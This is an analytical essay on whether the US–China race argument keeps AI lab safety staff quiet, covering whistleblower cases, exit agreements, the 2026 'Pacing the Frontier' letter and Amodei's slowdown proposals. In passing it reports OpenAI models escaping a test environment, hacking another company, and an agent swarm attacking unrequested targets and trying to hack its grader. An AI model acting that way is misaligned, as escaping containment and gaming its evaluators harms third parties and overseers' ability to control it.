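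The comparison is an absurd description of Anthropic, but it has the same structure as the American argument. Liu believes his own lab has better values and the other side will not stop, so he has to help his lab keep up. An Anthropic researcher who believes the same about Anthropic will see Liu's decision to keep working as a reason to go faster, and Liu can say the same about the researcher's decision.

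Zhang found overwhelming support for Liu's post in comments on Chinese technology forums, and sympathetic coverage in outlets including the state-owned Yicai. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to take it down. Zhang had also met a Chinese attendee at a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer who could hardly believe that Amodei's support for chip controls came from a sincere belief in democracy. Zhang thinks the people in China with the closest contact with American AI researchers are beginning to believe that only anti-Chinese ideology motivates those researchers.

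## Whether the argument keeps safety staff quiet

Companies usually publish their reasons when they weaken a safety promise, but employees who decide not to criticise their company publish nothing, which makes it much harder to tell whether the race argument influenced them.

### Why an employee might say nothing

Safety staff would have some reasons to stay quiet even if every AI company were American. Their contracts may forbid criticism, and their shares lose value if the public believes it. They may also think they can achieve more through influence inside the lab than through a public complaint, because managers listen to colleagues who haven't embarrassed them in the press.

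The race argument can give staff further reasons to stay quiet. Labs need to guard their research against Chinese spies, and rules written for that purpose can also stop staff from telling outsiders about a danger. Employees may expect politicians to accuse them of helping China if they speak out, or may believe that what they reveal would help a rival. Suppose a researcher learns that a new model is very good at hacking and that its weights are badly protected. Saying so publicly might force the lab to improve its security, but it would also tell foreign spies that the weights are valuable and easy to steal.

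Someone who worries that speaking out would do harm may keep quiet without any threat from the company. Changing the law would help only a little, because cancelling a gagging clause wouldn't remove that worry. A confidential way to reach an official who could act on the information would probably help more.

### Aschenbrenner's warning about Chinese theft

In the best-known dispute over China and a safety researcher's right to speak, the researcher was raising a foreign threat rather than playing it down. Leopold Aschenbrenner got into trouble at OpenAI after warning that the company was doing too little to stop foreign theft. He told the story in the June 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview about the essay series *Situational Awareness*.

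Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights and key algorithms from foreign actors. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he first showed it to a few colleagues and leaders, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI suffered what he described as a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, and human resources gave him a formal warning. Thezvi's *OpenAI #8* relays his account that human resources called worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party racist and unconstructive.

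OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, several months after the warning, for allegedly leaking confidential information. He had sent three outside researchers a document about preparing for AGI and asked for comments. He said this was normal at the company and that he had removed anything sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028, although the company had already published that it aimed to solve alignment within four years. Before the dismissal, a lawyer asked him whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return after the board removed him.

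Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him explicitly that the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him another warning. According to NDTV, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the issues he had raised internally and with the board were not the reasons for his dismissal, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the company's records.

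If his account is accurate, his fear of China made him speak about it, and OpenAI punished him for doing so. Someone who accepts the China version of the race argument has a strong reason to complain when a lab leaves its secrets unprotected. The remark he attributes to human resources also suggests that, at least in that office, being alarmed about Beijing was the socially risky position.

The dispute over the outside document has more to do with secrecy. A lab that takes espionage seriously needs strict rules about sharing, which make it easy to call an ordinary request for comments a leak. But neither side reports that OpenAI cited Chinese spying as its reason for treating the document as sensitive. Aschenbrenner himself wanted far more secrecy than OpenAI had.

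Soon after losing the job, he launched a hedge fund based on his forecasts. The fund manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. Few dismissed researchers could expect similar success, so his example is unlikely to reassure many colleagues.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024, a month after the dismissal, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't reveal that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had given up his shares so that the agreement would not bind him, according to Fortune (2024). Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, but the provision allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents. He called it one of the few times he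 had been "genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI". The company then released former employees from the promise.

Other labs had milder versions. In July of that year, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included similar clauses, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. Companies in many industries use such terms to protect their reputations, so the race with China isn't needed to explain them.

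On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers they feared were legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body. They wanted employees who made confidential information public to be protected only if other channels had failed, and they accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. Someone worried about helping China could have supported most of these proposals.

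The letter's signatures are better evidence than its text about why staff stay quiet. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, as were two former employees. Anonymity protects a person from dismissal or a lawsuit, but it doesn't stop the disclosure itself from helping a rival, so these six must have been worried mainly about what might happen to them. The letter can't show how many colleagues declined to sign for other reasons, including concern about China.

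### Leaving before criticising the race

Miles Brundage and Steven Adler criticised the race itself, but only when they were leaving OpenAI or had already left. Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, announced his departure in October 2024 in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He thought encouraging democracies to race against autocracies made labs more likely to cut corners on safety and China more likely to attack Taiwan. He expected the West to stay well ahead, but thought China had enough chips and talent to build very sophisticated systems, so the two sides would have to cooperate.

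Brundage also said that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's writing from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about. He accepted that a company needs some limits on what staff publish but thought OpenAI's had become too tight. He did not blame Chinese espionage for these limits, and a company whose papers attract so much attention would review them carefully even without that threat.

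Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years before leaving in November 2024. He did not say publicly that he had left until 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell sharply because investors were alarmed about DeepSeek. Many Americans reacted to DeepSeek by demanding faster AI development. Adler wrote on X that the AGI race was "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He said that no lab had solved alignment and that racing made it less likely that anyone would do so in time. He also thought that a lab willing to cut corners pushed careful labs to speed up.

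Both men criticized the race when public worry about China was high, which counts against the idea that safety researchers felt unable to do so. But by then they no longer needed OpenAI's approval. Their timing fits ordinary caution about an employer at least as well as it fits fear of being called soft on China.

### Coxon and the softened fears

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he therefore no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned OpenAI shares, which gave him a financial reason not to criticise that company, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

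*What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces part of Coxon's thread, which describes a kind of partial silence. He wrote that people high up in the labs often "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although they sounded frightened in private. This is direct testimony from someone who had worked at two labs, and it fits Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees worry most.

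But he said his motive was to sound sensible. Predictions of human extinction sound absurd to many people, and a researcher who makes them may lose the attention of journalists and officials. That would be true even if China had no labs. Executives also need to reassure customers. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon did blame a race for keeping staff at work, but that better explains why people stay than why they choose their words carefully.

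Less than an hour and a half after Coxon's posts, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with them and gave a numerical estimate of the risk. A senior employee was evidently able to say this while still at the company. He might have found it harder the day before, when he would have had to start the argument himself. He also defended Anthropic in the same post, which made his statement easier for the company to tolerate.

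### Robinson's exit and Bengio's call to leave

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Because his job was to tell the public how dangerous OpenAI's models were, his departure is more directly relevant than Coxon's to whether safety staff can speak openly. But his complaint about culture could refer to many things, and it is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI used the argument about racing China to keep him quiet.

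On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed people like Robinson in an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The essay challenges the belief that influence inside a lab is worth more than the freedom to speak outside it. That belief is hard to test from inside, because employees who never object in public can always say they are saving their influence for something more important. They may be right, but if the important moment never seems to arrive, the lab has benefited from a worried expert's work and reputation without giving up anything in return.

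There is a good argument against leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and those who stay complain less effectively. If Bengio persuaded only the most worried tenth of a lab's researchers to leave, its internal debates might become quieter. Someone who believes the company version of the race argument would add that the lab might then behave more like its careless rivals. The advice to leave looks better if many researchers leave together, because the lab would struggle to replace them, or if they then work for regulators and outside testers.

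### The attacks on Bernie Sanders

Bernie Sanders's experience in the spring of 2026 shows how a public figure could be treated for discussing AI safety with Chinese scientists. On 29 April he held a livestreamed panel of about 75 minutes at the Capitol on the existential risk from AI. The Chinese guests were Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. They joined over the internet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026).

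Critics attacked Sanders over the event before anyone had spoken. Fox News reports that Representative Pat Harrigan accused him of wanting to give China "a seat at the table" in American AI policy. A conservative commentator called Sanders a communist who looked to the Chinese Communist Party for leadership. Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, treated the event as collaboration with people close to the party. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Marc Andreessen joined the criticism.

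Some of the criticism had a factual basis. Xue chairs an expert committee on AI governance that China's science ministry backs, and Zeng is linked to the same committee. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, said he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but that Americans shouldn't discuss them in partnership with a foreign adversary. One can hold that view without thinking Sanders disloyal. Not all of the hostility was about the guests. Sanders had also proposed halting data centre construction, which the Democratic senator Mark Warner called "idiocy" and said would give China an edge.

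The guests' remarks were fairly mild. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) quotes Xue as calling the story of a US–China race inaccurate. He acknowledged that the geopolitical rivalry was real but wanted "safe zones" for cooperation on safety. Sanders had already answered his critics by pointing out that Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), he told reporters that if the presidents could meet, leading scientists from the two countries could too.

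By October Bessent was moving in that direction himself. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports him saying that the United States would propose a system with China for warning each other about AI incidents. A government negotiating is different from a senator inviting experts to a panel, but the accusation of helping Beijing still seems to depend heavily on who is doing the talking.

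Sanders could disregard the attacks because he is a senator with a national following and no employer to fire him. A researcher might need a visa or a security clearance, and their company might want government contracts. Watching the attacks could plausibly make such a person more careful, though no one seems to have shown that it did.

### When the accusation reached the labs

The accusations came closer to lab staff in September, when Elon Musk called Coxon's resignation post a "psy-op", meaning a campaign of psychological manipulation. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) covers this alongside claims that China or a domestic ideological group is behind the calls to slow AI. Musk may not have meant that Coxon was helping China, and on 12 September he himself agreed with an essay by Amodei calling for a slowdown. David Sacks, by then an outside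 adviser to Trump, pointed out that China had no comparable "doomer" groups and treated this as a sign that someone had manufactured the American campaign. Public pressure groups are rare in China, so the absence of doomer groups there is weak evidence about who is behind the American ones.

Trump went further on 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned. He wrote that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and warned "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. In another post he called people who say AI will destroy the world revolutionaries for an evil cause. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) connects these posts with a Justice Department notice two days later, which raised the possibility of criminal liability for people who further a foreign power's goals without notifying the government.

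Most of this was aimed at opponents of data centres. In June Senator Tom Cotton had asked the department to investigate a network of left-wing groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai, over its campaign against American AI infrastructure. But Trump's posts also referred to "leakers", a word that doesn't fit people protesting against a building site, and a lab employee could reasonably have felt included. The law on foreign agents is narrower than the posts. It covers people who act at a foreign principal's request or under its direction, so a researcher who independently calls for a slowdown would not have to register, even if the Chinese government favoured one.

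Crozier (2026) alleged in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic, an American company, were backing the warnings. Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the company's policy would help China, but didn't direct the charge at individual employees. No prominent politician seems to have publicly accused a named lab employee of working for Beijing. The nearest cases are Musk's attack on Coxon, which didn't clearly involve China, and Trump's attack, which named nobody.

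Siegel reports that on the same day as Trump's posts, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson answered a question about Amodei's concerns by warning against "fearmongering". The state-owned Global Times described the talk of a slowdown as part of a scheme to hold back Chinese AI. These reactions don't fit the idea of a plot that benefits Beijing. Siegel compares the American accusations with Ronald Reagan's 1982 claim that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the nuclear freeze movement. A Soviet-backed body had funded some Western peace groups, but the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said that Soviet agents had no significant influence on the freeze movement.

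Lab staff could still meet Chinese safety experts openly. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Concordia's head of international governance, Kwan Yee Ng, has complained that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement", but it evidently had not prevented all engagement at OpenAI. However, attending a visit that the company hosts is much safer for an employee than contacting Chinese researchers alone.

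### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some lab employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Developers of frontier models may not punish these employees for reporting or use contracts to prevent them from doing so. The law defines a catastrophe as, roughly, a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on their response to anyone who uses it.

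This meets part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted, because the danger need not be illegal. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson would probably have qualified. Coxon trained models, and Zarkesh, who wrote the November letter to former colleagues, ran research infrastructure, so the law might not have covered either of them. It also doesn't protect a post on X. An older Californian law covers employees in general, but mainly when they report a breach of the law.

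Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover employees and contractors in any role. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. They could win their job back and double pay for the time lost. The bill went to committee and had not passed by the end of 2025. If this Congress does not pass it, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced.

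The federal bill explicitly protects reports of security lapses that could let foreigners acquire AI technology. Aschenbrenner's memo would fit that description closely. Concern about China could therefore widen legal protection for lab staff, and it gives senators with little interest in misalignment a reason to vote for the bill.

National-security secrecy could narrow the protection again. If the government classified frontier research, giving details to a journalist could become a crime. Staff would then have to rely on the channels open to intelligence contractors, such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. California's attorney general might not be allowed to see the evidence. Under Aschenbrenner's plan for a few hundred researchers at a secure site, nearly everyone who understood the most powerful models would face these restrictions.

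Milder secrecy, such as redaction, can also matter. SB 53 lets companies remove passages from their published safety documents to protect national security or trade secrets, though they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. Some removals will be necessary, such as instructions for defeating a lab's security. An employee who thinks a company has used this exception to hide an embarrassing result can report it under the law, but only if their job fits the law's narrow definition of who is covered.

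### What can be inferred from silence

The number of people who speak up is a poor guide to the number who have doubts. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If the person who would have joined one rioter instead waits for two, only the first person riots, although the crowd's opinions have hardly changed. Lab staff may behave similarly, in which case one resignation can be followed by many statements or by none, and outsiders can't easily tell which to expect.

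People who do speak out can at least say what held them back before. Kokotajlo's case involved shares, Brundage mentioned the company's review of publications, and Coxon said senior colleagues wanted to sound sensible. None of them said fear of helping China had kept him quiet, which is modest evidence that ordinary reasons like these matter more.

The public cases are only modest evidence because the people who spoke are not a fair sample of those who didn't. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers with serious doubts, 60 keep quiet to protect their shares and 40 because they think criticism would help China. After they all leave and sell their shares, the 60 are free to speak, but the 40 say nothing because they still believe speaking would help China. Every critic an outsider hears from will talk about money, although concern about China kept 40 of the 100 quiet. The real share of researchers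 who keep quiet because of China could be anywhere from none to most, and the public cases would look much the same.

Records made at the time would be better evidence than later recollections. Examples would be a message from a reviewer refusing permission to publish a safety finding and citing Chinese espionage, or one from a manager telling a worried employee that going public would help China. No such message seems to have become public. Lawsuits sometimes bring internal messages to light, as Musk's did with the OpenAI founders' emails, and a dismissed employee who sued under SB 53 might be able to obtain messages of this kind.

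## The 2026 calls to slow down and the limit set by China

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 lab staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter asking the US government to help make it possible to control how fast AI advances. By early August the count had reached 1,324, according to Willison. If the race argument were keeping lab staff quiet, few of them should have been willing to sign.

By that summer, lab employees could discuss a slowdown in public, and many did. But the letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatories suggests, because many of them were agreeing with their own bosses and they asked for something that a firm believer in the race argument could support.

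### Who signed the July letter

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The disclosure gave people who had kept their doubts to themselves a public event to point to. Staff may therefore have said more in the letter, so soon after a shock, than they would have in an ordinary month.

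akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user who saved the list that evening as *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 867 people who gave their names and 267 who did not. Andrew Trask compared a slightly later count with the number of employees each company has on LinkedIn, in figures that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The table uses Trask's figures for the first three companies and akrolsmir's for Meta.

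| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Share of staff | The company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 199 | 1.9% | No immediate comment |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Declined to comment |

Google's percentage is approximate because Trask divided the number of Google signatories by the number of staff at Google DeepMind, and some signatories work elsewhere in Google. Across the three companies, about 4 per cent of staff had signed. The rest may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the letter, and the list doesn't show how many fall into each group.

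Senior people signed at a much higher rate than that average. Dario Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders signed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, along with Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Joe Carlsmith and Evan Hubinger signed, and so did Jacob Coxon, who resigned six weeks later. Ben Buchanan, the former White House adviser on AI, signed as a consultant to Anthropic. The list also includes an Anthropic recruiter and an account executive who sells to the public sector.

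Because so many executives signed, employees risked little by adding their names. An Anthropic employee who signed was taking the chief executive's side. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than three-quarters of the 2026 signatories gave their names, whereas all four signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Executives' approval may explain this difference better than greater courage among employees. The letters also differed in content, as the 2024 letter criticised the way companies treated their critics, while the 2026 letter made no demands of any company.

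Meta is a harder test because its chief executive opposed the idea. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published an objection the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising control was more dangerous. Sixty-two Meta employees had signed by that evening. Many had probably signed before they could read his objection, so even this isn't clear evidence of staff defying their employer. Mowshowitz noted that employees of Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, were conspicuously missing.

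### What the letter asked for

The statement warns that AI research may soon be automated and that capabilities could then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. It says society "may need the option to buy time", but every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

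The 1,134 AI staff did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that they wanted the option to slow down later, in case the technology outpaced its builders. The only country they named was the United States, though their use of the word "country" also covers China.

The letter concedes the central claim of the race argument, that slowing down alone is too risky. Employees could sign it comfortably whether they believe China would overtake America if America slowed down alone or think the contest with China is a fiction. The signatures therefore refute only the strong claim that the race argument stops staff from speaking about a slowdown at all. They don't show whether staff feel free to say that American labs should slow down whatever China does. A letter asking for that would be a much better test, and its organisers would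 probably struggle to get a chief executive to sign.

Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate, and he approves of it. The drafters asked for preparation instead of action, used "pacing" where earlier campaigners had said "pause", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcome could be. Each choice let more people sign. Leaving China out may have had the same effect, since the drafters would otherwise have had to say whether it was a partner or a threat.

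Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but said it was "softpedaling". He objected to its opening words about a dramatically better future. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commute.

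Signatories wrote more freely about geopolitics in their optional personal comments. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought a mechanism did not have to be global at first, because the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, feared an international race to the bottom in which "no nation will win". Christian Ryan of Anthropic, writing as a foreign national, considered an American-backed effort vital for "the liberties of the free world", which is closer to the version of the race argument about authoritarianism. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

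The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concludes from such comments that the signatories disagree. It also names two nonprofits that helped organise the statement, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. The disagreement mattered more after the letter, because someone then had to propose an actual slowdown and say what should happen about China.

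### Amodei's three steps

Amodei did so on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. One is that AI has advanced far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. The other is the accident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

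He also explains that he did not want a slowdown when campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, because he thought they had no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so a month of research on them is worth much more.

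This is a good argument about alignment research but a less convincing one about everything else that takes time. Governments could have used a slower 2023 to learn how to inspect data centres, draft laws and talk to Beijing. According to the letter Amodei had signed in July, the world still lacked such tools. He himself lists public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

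1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and as far as they can verify compliance.

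The evaluators would make promises checkable, which matters a great deal if rivals are to trust each other, but letting them in does not slow a lab down. Anthropic acted alone on the part of the plan that would slow it only a little, and made the part that would slow it a lot depend on its competitors. People who think unilateral slowdowns are useless will find that sensible, but it is also what one would expect from a company that didn't want to fall behind.

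### The lead as a budget for safety

The second step raises the question of how far the democracies can slow down while China carries on. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei's answer is that they can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead.

In effect, the rule lets American labs give up only as many months of progress as their measured lead. Suppose they are nine months ahead and Chinese labs keep their present speed. If the American labs worked at half speed, they would lose half a month of lead every month, and the lead would be gone after 18 months. At 80 per cent of full speed, it would last 45 months. In both cases, the American labs would give up nine months of progress in total.

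Amodei writes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By his own figures, America now leads by six to nine months, so the democracies cannot gain enough time by themselves, even if they use their entire lead and end up level with China. He would hardly want them to use it all, since in 2025 he told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might use six months of that lead for safety. The same proportion of today's lead is between six and ten weeks.

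The remaining time has to come from a longer lead or an agreement with Beijing, which is why export controls are so prominent in an essay about slowing down.

The budget might be larger than the measured lead if Chinese labs depend on American ones. *America First*, a Substack essay, suggests that coordination among US labs alone might slow the frontier and still preserve their lead. Suppose half of China's progress comes from following American models. Each month of progress that American labs gave up would set Chinese labs back half a month, so a nine-month lead would cover an 18-month slowdown, which is within the range Amodei wants. The essay admits that its argument is speculation, and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from what American models have already shown publicly. Nobody seems to have a good figure for this.

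*America First* also points out that labs could slow the release of new capabilities while slowing their internal work much less. Slower releases would give Chinese labs less to copy, but they would do little about Amodei's first worry, which is AI improving AI inside the labs.

The rule oddly ties the amount of caution to Chinese progress rather than to the danger. If DeepSeek published a much better model tomorrow, the rule would allow American labs less time for safety, although their own systems would be no easier to control. If Chinese progress stalled, it would allow a longer slowdown without any new evidence that one was needed. Basing the plan on danger would mean first estimating how much time safety requires and then looking for a way to get it.

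The rule also needs a single number for the lead, but an uncertainty of three months is a third to a half of the budget. It counts only the lead in models, whereas Parrack's argument that pacing may put the United States at little disadvantage relies on compute. Since the rule is only an upper limit, a lab could accept it and never slow down.

### What Amodei proposed in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five elements for a federal law. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test the models. Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had accepted voluntarily, would become compulsory. The other two elements deal with speed and go beyond what he had asked of Congress in June.

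One proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a much more capable new model to improve its future ones. A qualified agency could extend it substantially. The other would let the government slow the frontier as a whole by blocking the training, internal use or sale of models, for instance if a model reached a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. In the meantime, Anthropic would try a 14-day waiting period itself, and it delayed a large training run by six weeks.

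Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much delay each measure would cause. They generously assumed that the 60–90 day wait would apply to every improved model from January 2027. In that case, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if maintained throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing the training run while other research continued would cause a delay of two or three days. These figures are medians of very wide distributions.

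Even a five-month waiting period is shorter than the lowest estimate of the American lead, so the proposal would not use up that lead. This could be a coincidence, but it means Amodei has not yet proposed anything that his own rule would forbid. Lifland, who thinks safety needs many years, supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He also noted that the essay rarely mentions international coordination, which seems to imply that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small.

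In the November essay, Amodei takes the limit set by China for granted. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply to people who say "but China": America has other ways to restrain China, has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and needs to balance this worry against safety. Amodei backs three bills on chip exports and chip security. He also opposes any federal law that broadly stops states from regulating AI, the policy that Washington had most often used China to justify the year before.

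The September rule allowed no slowdown longer than the lead. If Mowshowitz reads the November wording correctly, it is less strict, and Amodei might accept some risk of losing the lead in return for enough safety, though he doesn't say how much.

He also rejected one common reading of his "race to the top", that Anthropic should hurry to finish a safe AI before a careless lab finishes a dangerous one. He wants competition for staff and customers to spread careful practices. For example, he tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. But he concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. An employee could easily take that as permission to hurry in the way he had rejected.

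### OpenAI joins in

OpenAI moved toward a similar but vaguer position. In its July endorsement, it said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman went a little further that week, saying on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down so that society could prepare, and telling reporters that he had discussed the need with White House officials.

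Altman replied to Amodei's September essay the day it appeared: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." In the same reply, he promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Reece (2026) quotes the reply in *Pacing the frontier* and considers the agreement a big event because the two men agree about so little. The agreement was also a change from March 2025, when OpenAI told the White House that state safety laws could cause America to lose its lead over China.

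However, the step Altman matched, a promise to let evaluators in, would slow OpenAI down very little. The promise is worth having, particularly from a company whose models had just attacked another firm, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to training anything more slowly. Both companies can say they want to pace the frontier and still wait for the government to make them do it.

### A gift to China, or a trap for it

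President Trump posted on 14 September, two days after the essay, about a conspiracy that only China was happy about. Leavy called the plan a gift to China and thought the president's instincts were correct. If the rule worked as Amodei intends, there would be no gift, because American labs would stop slowing down before China caught up. A critic therefore has to believe that the real lead is much shorter than people think, or that once a slowdown had begun, nobody would notice the lead shrinking in time or have the nerve to end the slowdown. The second is a serious worry, because laws and agencies are hard to reverse quickly, and the rule depends on somebody judging the lead correctly and acting within weeks.

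Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Karpf (2026), who wants much more regulation than Sacks does, had raised a related suspicion in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not think the industry should police itself.

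Amodei's motives are hard to infer from the plan. A general slowdown suits whichever company is ahead, because every company keeps its place. But a waiting period also hurts the leader, which loses the most because it has the best new model sitting unused. If a company wanted only protection from competitors, it would be strange for it to request that the government have power to block training runs, unless it was confident that the power would be used against others.

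Amodei tried harder to agree with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent than with any other official. Amodei's September passage on China begins by endorsing Bessent's view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "for the United States and the world". Amodei adds that Chinese projects would run misalignment risks that American companies were carefully preventing, and that even if those projects avoided misalignment, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

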